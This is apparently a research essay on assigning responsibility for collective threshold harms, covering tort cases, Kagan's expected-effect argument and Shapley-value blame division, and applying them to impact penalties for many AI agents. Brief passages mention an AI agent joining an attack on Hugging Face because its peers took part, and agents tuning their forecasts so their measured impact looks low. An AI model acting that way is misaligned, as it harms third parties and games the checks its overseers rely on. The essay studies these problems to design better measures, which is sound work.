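The paper on Robinson's island doubts that very small contributions matter morally. In its example, Mary drives a gas-guzzling car around the desert for fun. Her exhaust might make a drought hotter by a tiny fraction of a degree and so leave countless people very slightly thirstier. The paper suggests that this difference may be too insignificant to explain why the drive would be wrong.

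A designer who ignored all shares below some minimum would create a loophole for harms caused by many AI agents. A's 100 kg is a large contribution if one agent dumps it, but each contribution is trivial if 100,000 agents release a gram each. If the designer keeps the tiny shares, each agent receives a tiny penalty and the group still bears the right total.

Some of the pollutant may also have come from natural sources. If the river already contained 40 kg from these sources, A's share of the total would be 50%, B's would be 30%, and the natural share would be 20%. The designer must decide whether to leave the natural share unassigned or divide it between the companies.

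### Harm by removal

Hall's account of production may not cover the aquifer case, though it closely resembles the river case. Pollution adds something to the water, whereas a draw removes water, and the well fails because that water is missing. Hall argues that an absence cannot produce anything and, given modest assumptions about the laws of nature, that nothing can produce an absence. If the well's failure is just an absence of water, no draw produced it on his account.

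Suppose instead that the harm is the death of crops that needed the water. The agents removed something that would have kept the crops alive, just as Billy removed a pilot who would have stopped the bombing. Hall counts this kind of connection only as dependence, so with 100 agents drawing water, each agent's score would again be zero.

Hall leaves a similar case unresolved, in which a second escort would have shot down the enemy pilot if Billy had not fired. Billy's shot neither produced the bombing nor was needed for it, yet we are still inclined to give him some credit. Hall tentatively suggests holding fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire. This would not help with the well, because the other 99 agents did draw from it.

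A designer could instead describe the well in less detail. Hall imagines a device that fires only when it receives two signals. Seen from outside, both signals produce the firing. Inside the device, one signal works only by blocking something that would have stopped the other. Hall thinks that whether both signals count as producers depends on the level of description. We could likewise treat the well as a single device that breaks down when agents draw too much, and count every draw as a producer of the breakdown.

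Beckers and Vennekens's models offer another way out, since they treat "the bottle did not shatter" as a possible effect, just like "the bottle shattered". Beckers and Vennekens hold that dependence is always sufficient for causation and that production is always necessary for it. So an effect can't depend on an act unless the act also produces it, which Hall denies.

It seems better for a measure of impact to include harm caused by removing something. Sewage can kill fish by using up the oxygen in the water, and it would be strange to clear a company of responsibility on that basis if it would have been responsible for poisoning them. But including removal and prevention does not by itself give an amount for every contribution. An agent that disabled a limit on how much water others could pump may have been essential to the failure, but its share by amount is zero if it pumped no water itself.

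### Two fires

Courts have dealt with overdetermined harms for more than a century. American courts ordinarily begin with the but-for test, but CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence* explains that they may need another test when there are several causes or wrongdoers.

The leading case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1920. According to Casebriefs' summary, *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co*, the landowner claimed that a locomotive had started a fire in a bog near his land. The fire smouldered until October 12, 1918, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great fires arrived. On that account, the railway's fire preempted the great fire. But the jury had to consider whether the fires had mingled, and the judge told it to hold the railway liable if its fire was a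 "material or substantial element" in causing the damage. The Supreme Court upheld that instruction.

Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* explains that the case came to stand for the rule that a wrongdoer can be liable for harm that another sufficient cause would have done anyway. The jury instruction is close to a production account of causation, because it directs the jury to consider what the railway's fire did. It does not specify how large an element must be to count as substantial.

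In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (Owen, 1927), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided a clearer case of overdetermination. Sparks from a locomotive started one fire, and another fire of unknown origin came from the northwest. The two fires joined 940 feet from the plaintiff's property and destroyed it, though either would have destroyed it alone. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss.

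Owen's reasoning rests partly on production. A plaintiff who proves where a fire started and traces its course to the property has established liability unless the defendant shows an exception. Owen allowed that a railway might escape liability if its fire had joined one started by lightning, or if a far larger fire had absorbed it. The lightning exception doesn't fit Hall's third principle, because the railway's fire burns in the same way however the other fire started.

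The court held the railway liable for all the damage on grounds of practicality and fairness. Owen said that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each wrongdoer could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the victim would bear the loss. The court treated the fires as roughly equal in size, so under a division by amount the railway would have owed about half.

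The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American tort law, treats each of several acts as a factual cause of a harm if each alone would have been a but-for cause of it at the same time in the absence of the others (section 27). Sebok (2024) notes that this holds even if the other cause was innocent, so a fire started by lightning would no longer prevent the railway's fire from counting as a cause.

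The rule depends on whether each fire was sufficient to cause the harm, so nobody has to trace each fire's path. No single draw at the well is sufficient, but the Institute's official comment extends the rule to acts that are sufficient only in combination with others, much as Wright's test does. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, criticises this extension because courts could treat conduct as a cause when it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Section 36 of the Restatement limits this risk by excluding liability for trivial contributions to such a combination. Applied to AI agents, that exclusion would let an operator avoid liability by splitting a large contribution among many agents.

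Section 27 does not settle how much each wrongdoer must pay. According to Sebok's *Damages*, the Institute left that to a later rule, under which two wrongdoers who simultaneously cause a harm are both liable for all or part of the damages.

### Market shares and emissions

The Supreme Court of California used proportional shares in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), but for a different problem. Many companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer and could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court held that if a daughter sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company was liable for damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

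The court decided this on policy grounds. It thought that negligent manufacturers, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost, and that liability would encourage them to make safer drugs. The harm was not overdetermined, since other companies' pills had not injured the same daughter. The court used market share in place of the missing evidence about whose pills had injured her. A similar rule might suit a case in which one of many identical AI agents did some damage and nobody can tell from the logs which one it was.

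A company's share of greenhouse gas emissions measures the amount it added. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, argued that melting glaciers threatened to flood his house. He wanted RWE, a German energy company, to pay for protection in proportion to its share of global industrial emissions, which his claim originally put at 0.47%. He lost, and Eco-Business' *Questions over climate responsibility are no longer political. They are legal* describes the defeat as a lost battle in a continuing campaign.

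The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim against RWE on May 28, 2025, because the danger to the claimant's house was not concrete enough. It estimated about a 1% chance that floodwater would reach the house within 30 years. The court also said that German property law could in principle make a large emitter pay for protection in proportion to its share of emissions, even if the threatened property was far away. That reasoning supports dividing liability by amount contributed, but the court did not order RWE to pay anything.

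A newer German case concerns damage that has already happened. According to EconoTimes' *Sindh Farmers Take German Emitters to Court Over 2022 Flood Losses*, 39 farmers are seeking damages from RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials for losses in Pakistan's 2022 floods. The farmers estimate the companies' shares of global industrial emissions at 0.68% and 0.12%, respectively. Both companies deny wrongdoing. eNCA's *Pakistan farmers in long fight to make German firms pay for flood damage* (2026) describes how one of the farmers, Abdul Hafeez Khoso, visited Germany to file the case.

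Even if a court accepted those shares, it would have to decide which losses to apply them to. Some flooding might have happened without climate change, in which case 0.68% of all the losses would be too much to charge RWE. If the extra water did harm only once it overtopped a riverbank, the court would also face the threshold problem, because the bank might have overflowed without RWE's emissions.

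## The chance of tipping a threshold

A company deciding how much to emit cannot know whether its emissions will be the ones that make a river flood. Some philosophers think counterfactual dependence still matters because of this uncertainty. On their view, an agent that doesn't know the total should estimate the chance that its contribution will be pivotal and multiply that chance by the harm. A contribution that will almost certainly make no difference can still have a substantial expected effect, because the harm it might trigger is so large.

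### Kagan's argument

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, develops this reply for consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. He imagines a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken, and assumes that the chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it. But the chicken is already dead, and the butcher orders a new crate of 25 only after selling another 25.

1. The butcher's orders respond to sales, so some number of purchases must trigger a new order. Here, one purchase in 25 does.
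2. The shopper has no idea how many chickens other people will buy that day, so the chance that this purchase triggers an order is 1 in 25.
3. A purchase that triggers an order leads the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens.
4. The expected effect of one purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.
5. One chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, and people who don't know what their acts will do should go by the expected results. So the shopper should not buy the chicken.

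If the butcher orders a crate of *T* chickens after every *T* sales, a purchase has a 1/*T* chance of affecting *T* chickens. The expected effect is one chicken whatever the value of *T*, so the shopper doesn't need to know the crate size.

Kagan then corrects the first step, because a buyer's place in the queue doesn't matter. Suppose customers buy 67 chickens in a day. The butcher orders two crates, but he would also have ordered two after 66 sales, so no single purchase made a difference, not even the fiftieth. If customers buy exactly 50, each of the 50 purchases makes a difference, since the butcher would have ordered only one crate after 49 sales. The shopper's purchase therefore matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. For someone who knows nothing about the total, the chance of that is still 1 in 25.

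In effect, Kagan averages the but-for score over all the totals the shopper thinks possible. The score is 25 chickens at one in every 25 totals and zero at the others, so the average is one chicken.

The average is the same as each buyer's equal share of the chickens, but Kagan rejects equal shares as a measure of what someone did. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal shares credit each person with five lives, which would justify the fifth person in joining the group instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die, even though joining saves nobody.

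Kagan also accepts that the argument fails for a shopper who knows the total. In one variation, the shopper learns from a reliable source that other customers will buy exactly 66 chickens that day. The expected harm of buying one more is then zero, and a consequentialist would object only to side effects, such as encouraging others. Kagan thinks shoppers rarely get such information. An AI agent that can read a server's load or its peers' messages may get comparable information quite often.

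### The well and the river

At the well, an agent's draw is pivotal only if exactly 59 of the other 99 agents draw. Suppose the agent thinks the number of others who draw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The chance of exactly 59 is 1/100, so the expected harm of drawing is *H*/100. If all 100 agents reason this way and draw, the expected harms they calculate sum to *H*.

Now suppose the agent thinks that each of the others will draw with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly 59 draw is

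C(99, 59) × 0.9⁵⁹ × 0.1⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

where C(99, 59) is the number of ways to choose 59 agents from 99. The agent expects about 89 others to draw, give or take three, so 59 is extremely unlikely. Even if the failure of the well did a trillion dollars of damage, the expected damage from one draw would be less than a fifth of a cent.

The expected harm can also be much larger than an equal share. If each of the others draws with probability 0.6, the most likely totals lie close to the threshold, and the chance of being pivotal is about 8%. The physical situation is the same in all three calculations, and only the agent's beliefs differ.

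The calculation with equally likely totals assumes an agent has no idea how likely another agent is to draw. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, every total from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Most agents would have some information about this. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the others draw with probability 0.9, and otherwise has no idea. Its chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of that chance comes from the remaining 1%. The expected effect therefore depends mainly on how much the agent doubts its own forecast.

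In the river, suppose that each company dumps its whole load or nothing, and that each thinks the other will dump with probability *q*.

| Threshold | A's expected score | B's expected score | Scores if *q* = 0.5 | Scores if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | *qH* | *qH* | 0.5*H* and 0.5*H* | 0.9*H* and 0.9*H* |
| 80 kg | *H* | 0 | *H* and 0 | *H* and 0 |
| 50 kg | (1 − *q*)*H* | (1 − *q*)*H* | 0.5*H* and 0.5*H* | 0.1*H* and 0.1*H* |

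If the threshold is 50 kg, each company scores above zero when it is unsure whether the other will pollute, but its score shrinks as it becomes surer that the other will. If the threshold is 80 kg, B scores zero even when it is unsure, because its 60 kg doesn't affect whether the threshold is crossed, whatever A does.

Not knowing the threshold has a different effect. Suppose both companies know that they will dump 160 kg between them and that this will kill the fish, but think every whole number of kilograms from 1 to 160 is equally likely to be the threshold. A's load is pivotal at the 100 thresholds above 60 kg, and B's at the 60 thresholds above 100 kg. Their expected scores are therefore 62.5% and 37.5% of *H*, exactly their shares of the total dumped. This gives a but-for justification for dividing harm by amount, but only for someone who knows that little about the threshold.

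### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that an ordinary shopper resembles the agent with a good forecast more than the one that knows nothing. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that sales will not stop exactly at that threshold. If monthly sales averaged 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, for instance, the chance of selling exactly 18,001 would be about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of practically zero.

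Budolfson concludes that Kagan's second step is invalid. The chance of being pivotal depends mostly on how far the expected total lies from the nearest threshold, so not knowing how many people will act doesn't make that chance 1/*n*. Real supply chains contain buffers like Richard's spare shirts. Wholesalers sell leftover meat for dog food, and in a bad year ranchers feed their cattle less before they consider breeding fewer.

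If buffers make individual purchases harmless, a producer could make its customers blameless by adding more buffers. Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately raise and waste extra animals so that no single purchase affects how many suffer.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends most of Kagan's conclusion. Buffers move thresholds farther apart but do not remove them, and crossing a rarer threshold will usually have a larger effect. Price changes too small to alter this year's herd can still influence which ranchers stay in business. The expected effect is negligible only if a shopper knows roughly where the thresholds are and how much other people will buy. Budolfson's readers have this information about Richard's T-shirts, but Hedden argues that even industry experts lack it for the world's chickens. Polls give voters such information, so Hedden accepts that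 a vote in a lopsided election has little expected effect.

A purchase can also do more harm than good when its expected effect is smaller than the average. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one chicken is not worth it even if that adds only 0.01 of a chicken to expected production.

Hedden acknowledges a weak point in his defence in a footnote. A shopper could be completely unsure what the demand and the thresholds are, yet know that demand is far from any threshold because someone has arranged it that way. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. Such an arrangement is much more plausible for a server, since engineers normally choose its capacity to leave a margin above the load they expect. An agent that knows neither the load nor the capacity can still be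 fairly confident that one more request won't cause an outage.

The philosopher Richard Chappell gives Budolfson a different answer in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He argues that the best reasons for thinking an individual's restraint pointless apply equally to the group. If the people willing to give up chicken are too few to get through the buffers, they achieve nothing together, so there is no conflict between what each should do and what all should do. This holds for customers of the shirt printer Richard, who might well keep printing 20,000 shirts for a while even if all of them stopped buying. But the argument fails for the well, because 41 agents could save it by abstaining together, even though an agent that is sure the other 99 will draw has no expected effect.

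When people use a resource continuously, one person's contribution may also change only when a threshold is crossed. If one driver's emissions take the atmosphere past a threshold, another driver's would have done so a fraction of a second later. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses John Broome's reply that even so short a delay could change the weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nefsky answers that a random change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. She allows a tiny chance that one driver's emissions make things worse, because global emissions may one day peak and the peak may fall exactly at a threshold. Similarly, if a well never refills, abstaining only delays its failure unless the agents stop drawing at some point.

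Nefsky thinks the expected-effect approach fails whatever the chance is. If the chance is too small, the approach permits Ms. Lavish to drive her SUV for pleasure every Sunday. If the chance is large enough for the approach to forbid those drives, the approach also forbids Ms. Green, who hardly uses her car, from making a rare trip to hike in the woods, since her drive can have the same emissions and give the same pleasure. This is a serious objection to a theory of what people owe, but it matters less for a measure of impact, because two drives with the same emissions should get the same score.

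### Harms without a sharp threshold

An act's expected harm can be calculated by multiplying a chance by a harm only if there is a threshold the act might cross. Kagan considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel any change, but all thousand together cause agony. If no switch makes the pain worse, the expected harm of flipping any particular one is zero.

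Kagan replies that such a machine is impossible. Suppose the victim is asked "are you in pain?" after each switch is turned on. The answer is no with no switches on and yes with all of them on, so it must change at some switch. At least one switch therefore makes a difference the victim can perceive. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) reports Nefsky's objection that this reasoning relies on the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Philosophers have no agreed solution to that paradox, so she thinks Kagan can't use this reasoning to rule the machine out.

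Hedden avoids the question of when pain begins by comparing how painful the settings are. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it isn't. So at least one switch increases the pain, even if the victim can't tell which. Pain can change without the victim noticing, just as two objects can differ slightly in temperature and give the same thermometer reading.

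Hedden still finds two kinds of case that the expected-effect argument cannot handle. In the first, infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many flip theirs. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no flip has any chance of mattering. In the second, some outcomes are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. A series of steps could then lead to a worse outcome even though no single step made the outcome worse. Hedden argues that a suitable decision theory would still forbid most such steps.

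Chappell goes further in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), arguing that it is incoherent, or at least unmotivated, to suppose that contributions could do harm together if no increase in their number ever made a difference. One of the fallacies is to treat a tiny chance as no chance. Another is to suppose that a system responds to large changes but never to small ones, when enough small changes make a large one. A third is to assume that the facts are vague because the word describing them is. There may be no exact point at which a fish stock stops being "healthy", but the number of fish is exact, and at some point removing one more changes what happens to the stock.

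For AI agents, the designer can often avoid this dispute by choosing what to measure. If each request slows a website by a microsecond, no user will notice a single request, but the measured delay grows with every one. The well doesn't raise the problem, because its threshold is exact. Chappell's claim is also true of the well, since the sixtieth draw crosses the threshold, but it doesn't follow that the hundredth draw matters.

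In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) presents her own solution using Derek Parfit's example of ten thousand people who each have a pint of water and can pour it into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which seems too little to affect how he feels. Nefsky argues that adding a pint can still help to relieve the men's thirst, even if it makes no difference to how thirsty they are.

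*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the agent acts, it is still possible both that the outcome will fail to occur partly because too few people act in that way, and that it will occur partly because enough do. Passengers bailing out a sinking ship don't meet these conditions if infallible pumps will save it anyway. Their bailing is then superfluous, even though it may be part of what keeps the ship afloat.

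On Nefsky's account, an agent at the well that thinks each of the others will draw with probability 0.9 can help to save the well by abstaining, because the well's survival is still barely possible. If the agent is certain that the other 99 will draw, it can't help. So this account also provides no reason to abstain when the agent knows enough, and when it does provide one, it doesn't quantify it. Asker objects that the account fails by the standards Nefsky applied to its rivals, one of which is that the reason must be too weighty for minor inconvenience to override. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, takes a middle position, on which people must contribute only if they can raise the probability of the outcome to an appropriate extent.

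### Degree of blame

The expected-effect argument averages but-for scores. The degree of blame in *Responsibility and blame* averages degrees of responsibility instead, using what the agent believed before it acted:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. After they fire, the marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who had the live bullet but was wrongly certain that he didn't would have degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0.

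The two kinds of average differ greatly at the well:

| Belief about the other 99 agents | Chance of being pivotal | Degree of blame for drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of drawers is equally likely | 0.01 | about 0.043 |
| Each draws with probability 0.6 | about 0.08 | about 0.20 |
| Each draws with probability 0.9 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.032 |
| All 99 will draw | 0 | 1/41, or about 0.024 |

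When the agent's forecast changes from 0.6 to 0.9, its chance of being pivotal falls by a factor of about 50 trillion, but its degree of blame falls by a factor of six. Like the degree of responsibility, the degree of blame doesn't divide the harm among the agents. If all 100 agents draw and share the second belief, their degrees of blame sum to about 20.

### The fisher who expects the worst

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, return to the difference an act makes. They compare the act with each alternative and calculate

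blameworthiness = *δ* × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

Here *δ* is how much the act raised the probability of the harm compared with the alternative, or zero if it did not raise it. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. The larger *N* is, the less this cost reduces blameworthiness. An act's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, *δ* is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to zero.

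In the well example, *δ* is the chance that exactly 59 others draw. Leaving costs aside, an agent's degree of blameworthiness therefore equals the chance of being pivotal calculated above.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the formula to a group of fishers whose stock will collapse if more than a couple of them fail to limit their catch. None does, and the stock collapses. Each fisher is part of the cause, but one who believed, perhaps with good reason, that hardly anyone else would limit their catch has a very low degree of blameworthiness. That degree falls further as the number of fishers grows and as the expected catch rises further above the limit.

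The two researchers find this result "somewhat disconcerting". If each of *N* fishers justifiably expects all the others to overfish, each may deserve much less blame than the intuitive share of 1/*N*. They suggest also judging the fishers as one collective agent, which could have saved the stock, but leave open how to distribute its blame among the members.

They also don't always use the agent's own probabilities. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, but they would judge him by the probability he should have assigned. This partly answers Naiff and Goel's worry that an AI agent would adjust its model until its impact looked low, since a designer could calculate the penalty from a forecast the agent doesn't control. But it doesn't change the fishers' case, because their low blameworthiness comes from a correct forecast.

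### Predicting the other agents

An impact penalty based on expected effects would penalize an agent by *β* times the harm times the chance of being pivotal. An agent that thinks all totals equally likely would abstain if *β* exceeded 100*w*/*H*, where *w* is the value of a unit of water. If all 100 agents did this, none would draw, although 59 could do so without harm. An agent that expects each of the others to draw with probability 0.9 would keep drawing unless *β* were about six trillion times larger, so no single value of *β* suits both kinds of agent.

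To calculate the penalty, the agent therefore needs the probability that one particular number of others will draw. That number may be far from the average, so a good estimate of the average is not enough. The agent also needs to know whether the others decide independently. If there is a 90% chance that all 99 draw and a 10% chance that none do, the average is the same as when each draws independently with probability 0.9, but the chance that exactly 59 draw is zero. Copies of one model that see the same data might behave like this.

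The model must also predict how the others would react if the agent abstained. Venkatesh discusses a chemist, George, who can refuse a job developing chemical weapons but knows that another scientist would take it and do equivalent work. George's decision to take the job has no expected effect, even though the job itself has a large one. The same can happen with emissions permits. If one household emits less, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms buy the ones they leave. It would also happen with agents that share a fixed computing budget if a scheduler gave every unused unit to the next agent in line.

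The agents' predictions also affect each other. Suppose each of the 100 agents at the well predicts that the other 99 will draw. Each expects no penalty, so all of them draw, however large *β* is, and the prediction comes true. A prediction that exactly 59 particular agents will draw can also be self-fulfilling if *βH* is greater than *w*. Each of the other 41 would then be pivotal and would abstain, and the well would survive. The penalty can't move the agents from the first outcome to the second, because no agent can reduce its own penalty by holding back first.

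Messages between agents could make the bad outcome more likely. An agent that announced it was going to draw would lower the expected penalty for every other agent that already expected the threshold to be passed, much as the Friends of Chicken Consumption do for the shopper. One of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face decided to continue because its peers were already taking part. If it also believed the attack would succeed without it, an expected-impact penalty would have given it no reason to stop.

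## Dividing a joint harm among agents

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested judging a group of fishers as one agent, but left open how to divide its blame among the members. Friedenberg and Halpern propose an answer in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). In their example, 100 fishers live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisher's blameworthiness is again close to zero, so Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the whole group's blame and then divide it.

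### Group blame

The formula for a group has the same form as the one for a single agent:

group blame = *δ* × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

Here *δ* is how much the group could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, and the extra cost includes the effort of getting the members to coordinate. The group's blame is close to 1 if the fishers could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, and close to 0 if no two of them speak the same language.

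Under this formula, 100 agents with no way to communicate could ruin a well and receive almost no blame, even as a group. That may be a fair judgement of blame, but the harm is the same whether or not they could communicate. To measure impact, it makes more sense to leave out the costs and start from the whole harm, *H*.

A member who opposed the outcome can still bear some of a group's blame if she could have helped the others change it. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote against it, so it fails. One member voted for the bill but could have joined the others in pressuring colleagues. Judged by her own beliefs, her degree of blameworthiness is about 0.022. For a member with the same beliefs who voted against the bill, the figure is about 0.073, or 0.120 if changing her vote would have been easier.

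### The Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern want any division of group blame to satisfy three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the members' shares add up to the group's blame.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

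Young proved in 1985 that the only rule satisfying all three is the Shapley value, which Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and record how much harm each one adds when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

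The sum runs over every group *S* that does not include agent *i*. Here *n* is the number of agents, and *v*(*S*) is the harm that would occur if only the members of *S* acted. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of *S* come before agent *i*.

Friedenberg and Halpern instead consider how much harm each group could have prevented while everyone else carried on. If the costs are left out, their method gives the same shares, because reversing every order turns one calculation into the other. At the well, the sixtieth agent to draw in one order causes the failure. The same agent is the forty-first to abstain in the reversed order, where its abstaining prevents the failure.

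In the aquifer case, whichever agent comes sixtieth in an order adds *H*, and the others add nothing. Each of the 100 agents comes sixtieth in one hundredth of the orders, so each receives *H*/100. If *n* agents draw and *n* is at least 60, each of them receives *H*/*n*, and an agent that abstains receives nothing.

The two-polluter case has only two orders, so we can list both. The second and third columns show which company's load kills the fish.

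| Threshold | A joins first | B joins first | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | B's | A's | *H*/2 | *H*/2 |
| 80 kg | A's | A's | *H* | 0 |
| 50 kg | A's | B's | *H*/2 | *H*/2 |

The shares add up to *H* at every threshold, whereas the but-for scores added up to 2*H*, *H* and 0. Lando and Schweizer (2021) point out in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that, for two parties, the Shapley value is the average of the harm for which a party was necessary and the harm for which it was sufficient. A therefore gets a share both at 120 kg, where its load was necessary but not sufficient, and at 50 kg, where its load was sufficient but not necessary.

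The size of a load matters only because it determines which groups can reach the threshold. When the threshold is 50 kg, A's extra 40 kg does not increase its share. But size can have an effect that the degree of responsibility does not reflect. If three companies dump 70, 50 and 20 kg and the fish die at 60 kg, each company has a degree of 1/2. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the harm, because the largest company's load crosses the threshold in four of the six orders in which the loads can be added.

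The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one agent. Suppose 100 small agents dump 1 kg each in place of A, and the threshold is 80 kg. B's load now crosses the threshold if between 20 and 79 of the small agents come before it, which happens in 60 of B's 101 equally likely positions in the order. B's share rises from zero to about 59%, though nothing in the river has changed. An operator could use this to shift blame to a competitor by replacing one large agent with many small ones. Shares by amount avoid this problem because they depend only on the kilograms.

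*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to harms that depend partly on chance. In one example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. A crash occurs only if neither stops, so its probability would have been 0.12 even with both braking. Mu and Najib divide only the avoidable 0.88, giving 0.64 to the first vehicle and 0.24 to the second.

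Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first receives a larger share because it was better able to prevent the crash. This gives its maker a bad incentive, since fitting worse brakes that made it as likely to skid as the second vehicle would halve its share to 0.32.

The efficiency axiom is also open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper's 1968 comparison of a group's responsibility to a stew. The stew's taste depends on how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has a definite share of it. Someone who accepts the comparison could still use Shapley values to set penalties, but not to measure what each agent did.

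### The cost of the calculation

With 100 agents, the formula requires the harm from each of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of ways to explain a model's predictions, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 participants. For larger groups, researchers can sample orders of the agents at random and average the results. This estimate has no systematic error, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

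Threshold harms are easier. They have the same structure as a weighted vote, in which members hold different numbers of votes and need a certain total to win. According to *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025), exact calculation for such votes is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions. But the paper describes an algorithm whose running time grows with *n*²*q*, where *n* is the number of members and *q* is the total needed. For 100 agents of different sizes and a threshold of 60 units, that is on the order of 600,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

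A more serious difficulty is finding out what each imagined group would have done. In the well case, the answer follows from the threshold. For the attack on Hugging Face, someone would have to estimate what any subset of the 700 participants could have achieved without the rest, which faster algorithms would not make easier.

### Blame rules that conflict

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several rules for assigning blame to the members of a team that does worse than it could have. Their marginal contribution rule is a but-for test that blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index averages the effects an agent adds to different sets of other agents, but it gives every set equal weight.

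Their own rule, average participation, calculates how much the members of each set of agents could have improved the result together. It divides that amount equally among the members who make a difference in at least one set, then averages over all the sets.

The table applies these rules to the two worked examples, counting only the harm and not what the agents gain by causing it.

| Rule | River, 120 kg | River, 80 kg | River, 50 kg | Well, total for 100 agents |
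|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | *H* and *H* | *H* and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | *H*/2 and *H*/2 | *H* and 0 | *H*/2 and *H*/2 | *H* |
| Banzhaf index | *H*/2 and *H*/2 | *H* and 0 | *H*/2 and *H*/2 | about 1.30*H* |
| Average participation | *H*/2 and *H*/2 | 2*H*/3 and 0 | *H*/6 and *H*/6 | about 0.97*H* |

Triantafyllou and colleagues found similar differences in a simulation of four agents moving through a graph. The team earned a reward at each step if at least *m* agents chose the lower level, but all four always chose the upper one. When *m* was 1, any agent could have secured the reward alone, and the total blame under marginal contribution exceeded the team's loss. When *m* was 2, the same method gave no blame to anyone. Total blame equaled the loss at every *m* under the Shapley value and fell as *m* rose under average participation.

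The Shapley value fails a different test, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity. They want a rule never to give an agent more blame for switching to behaviour that leaves the team at least as well off, while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. They prove that no rule can satisfy this condition together with efficiency, symmetry, and the requirement that agents who contribute nothing receive no blame.

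The river with a 50 kg threshold shows why. Suppose B dumps its load and A does not. A contributes nothing, so its blame must be zero. If A also dumps, the fish are no worse off, since B's load has already killed them. Performance monotonicity therefore doesn't allow A's blame to rise above zero. The same argument applies to B, so when both companies dump, neither can receive any blame, and the shares cannot add up to the harm.

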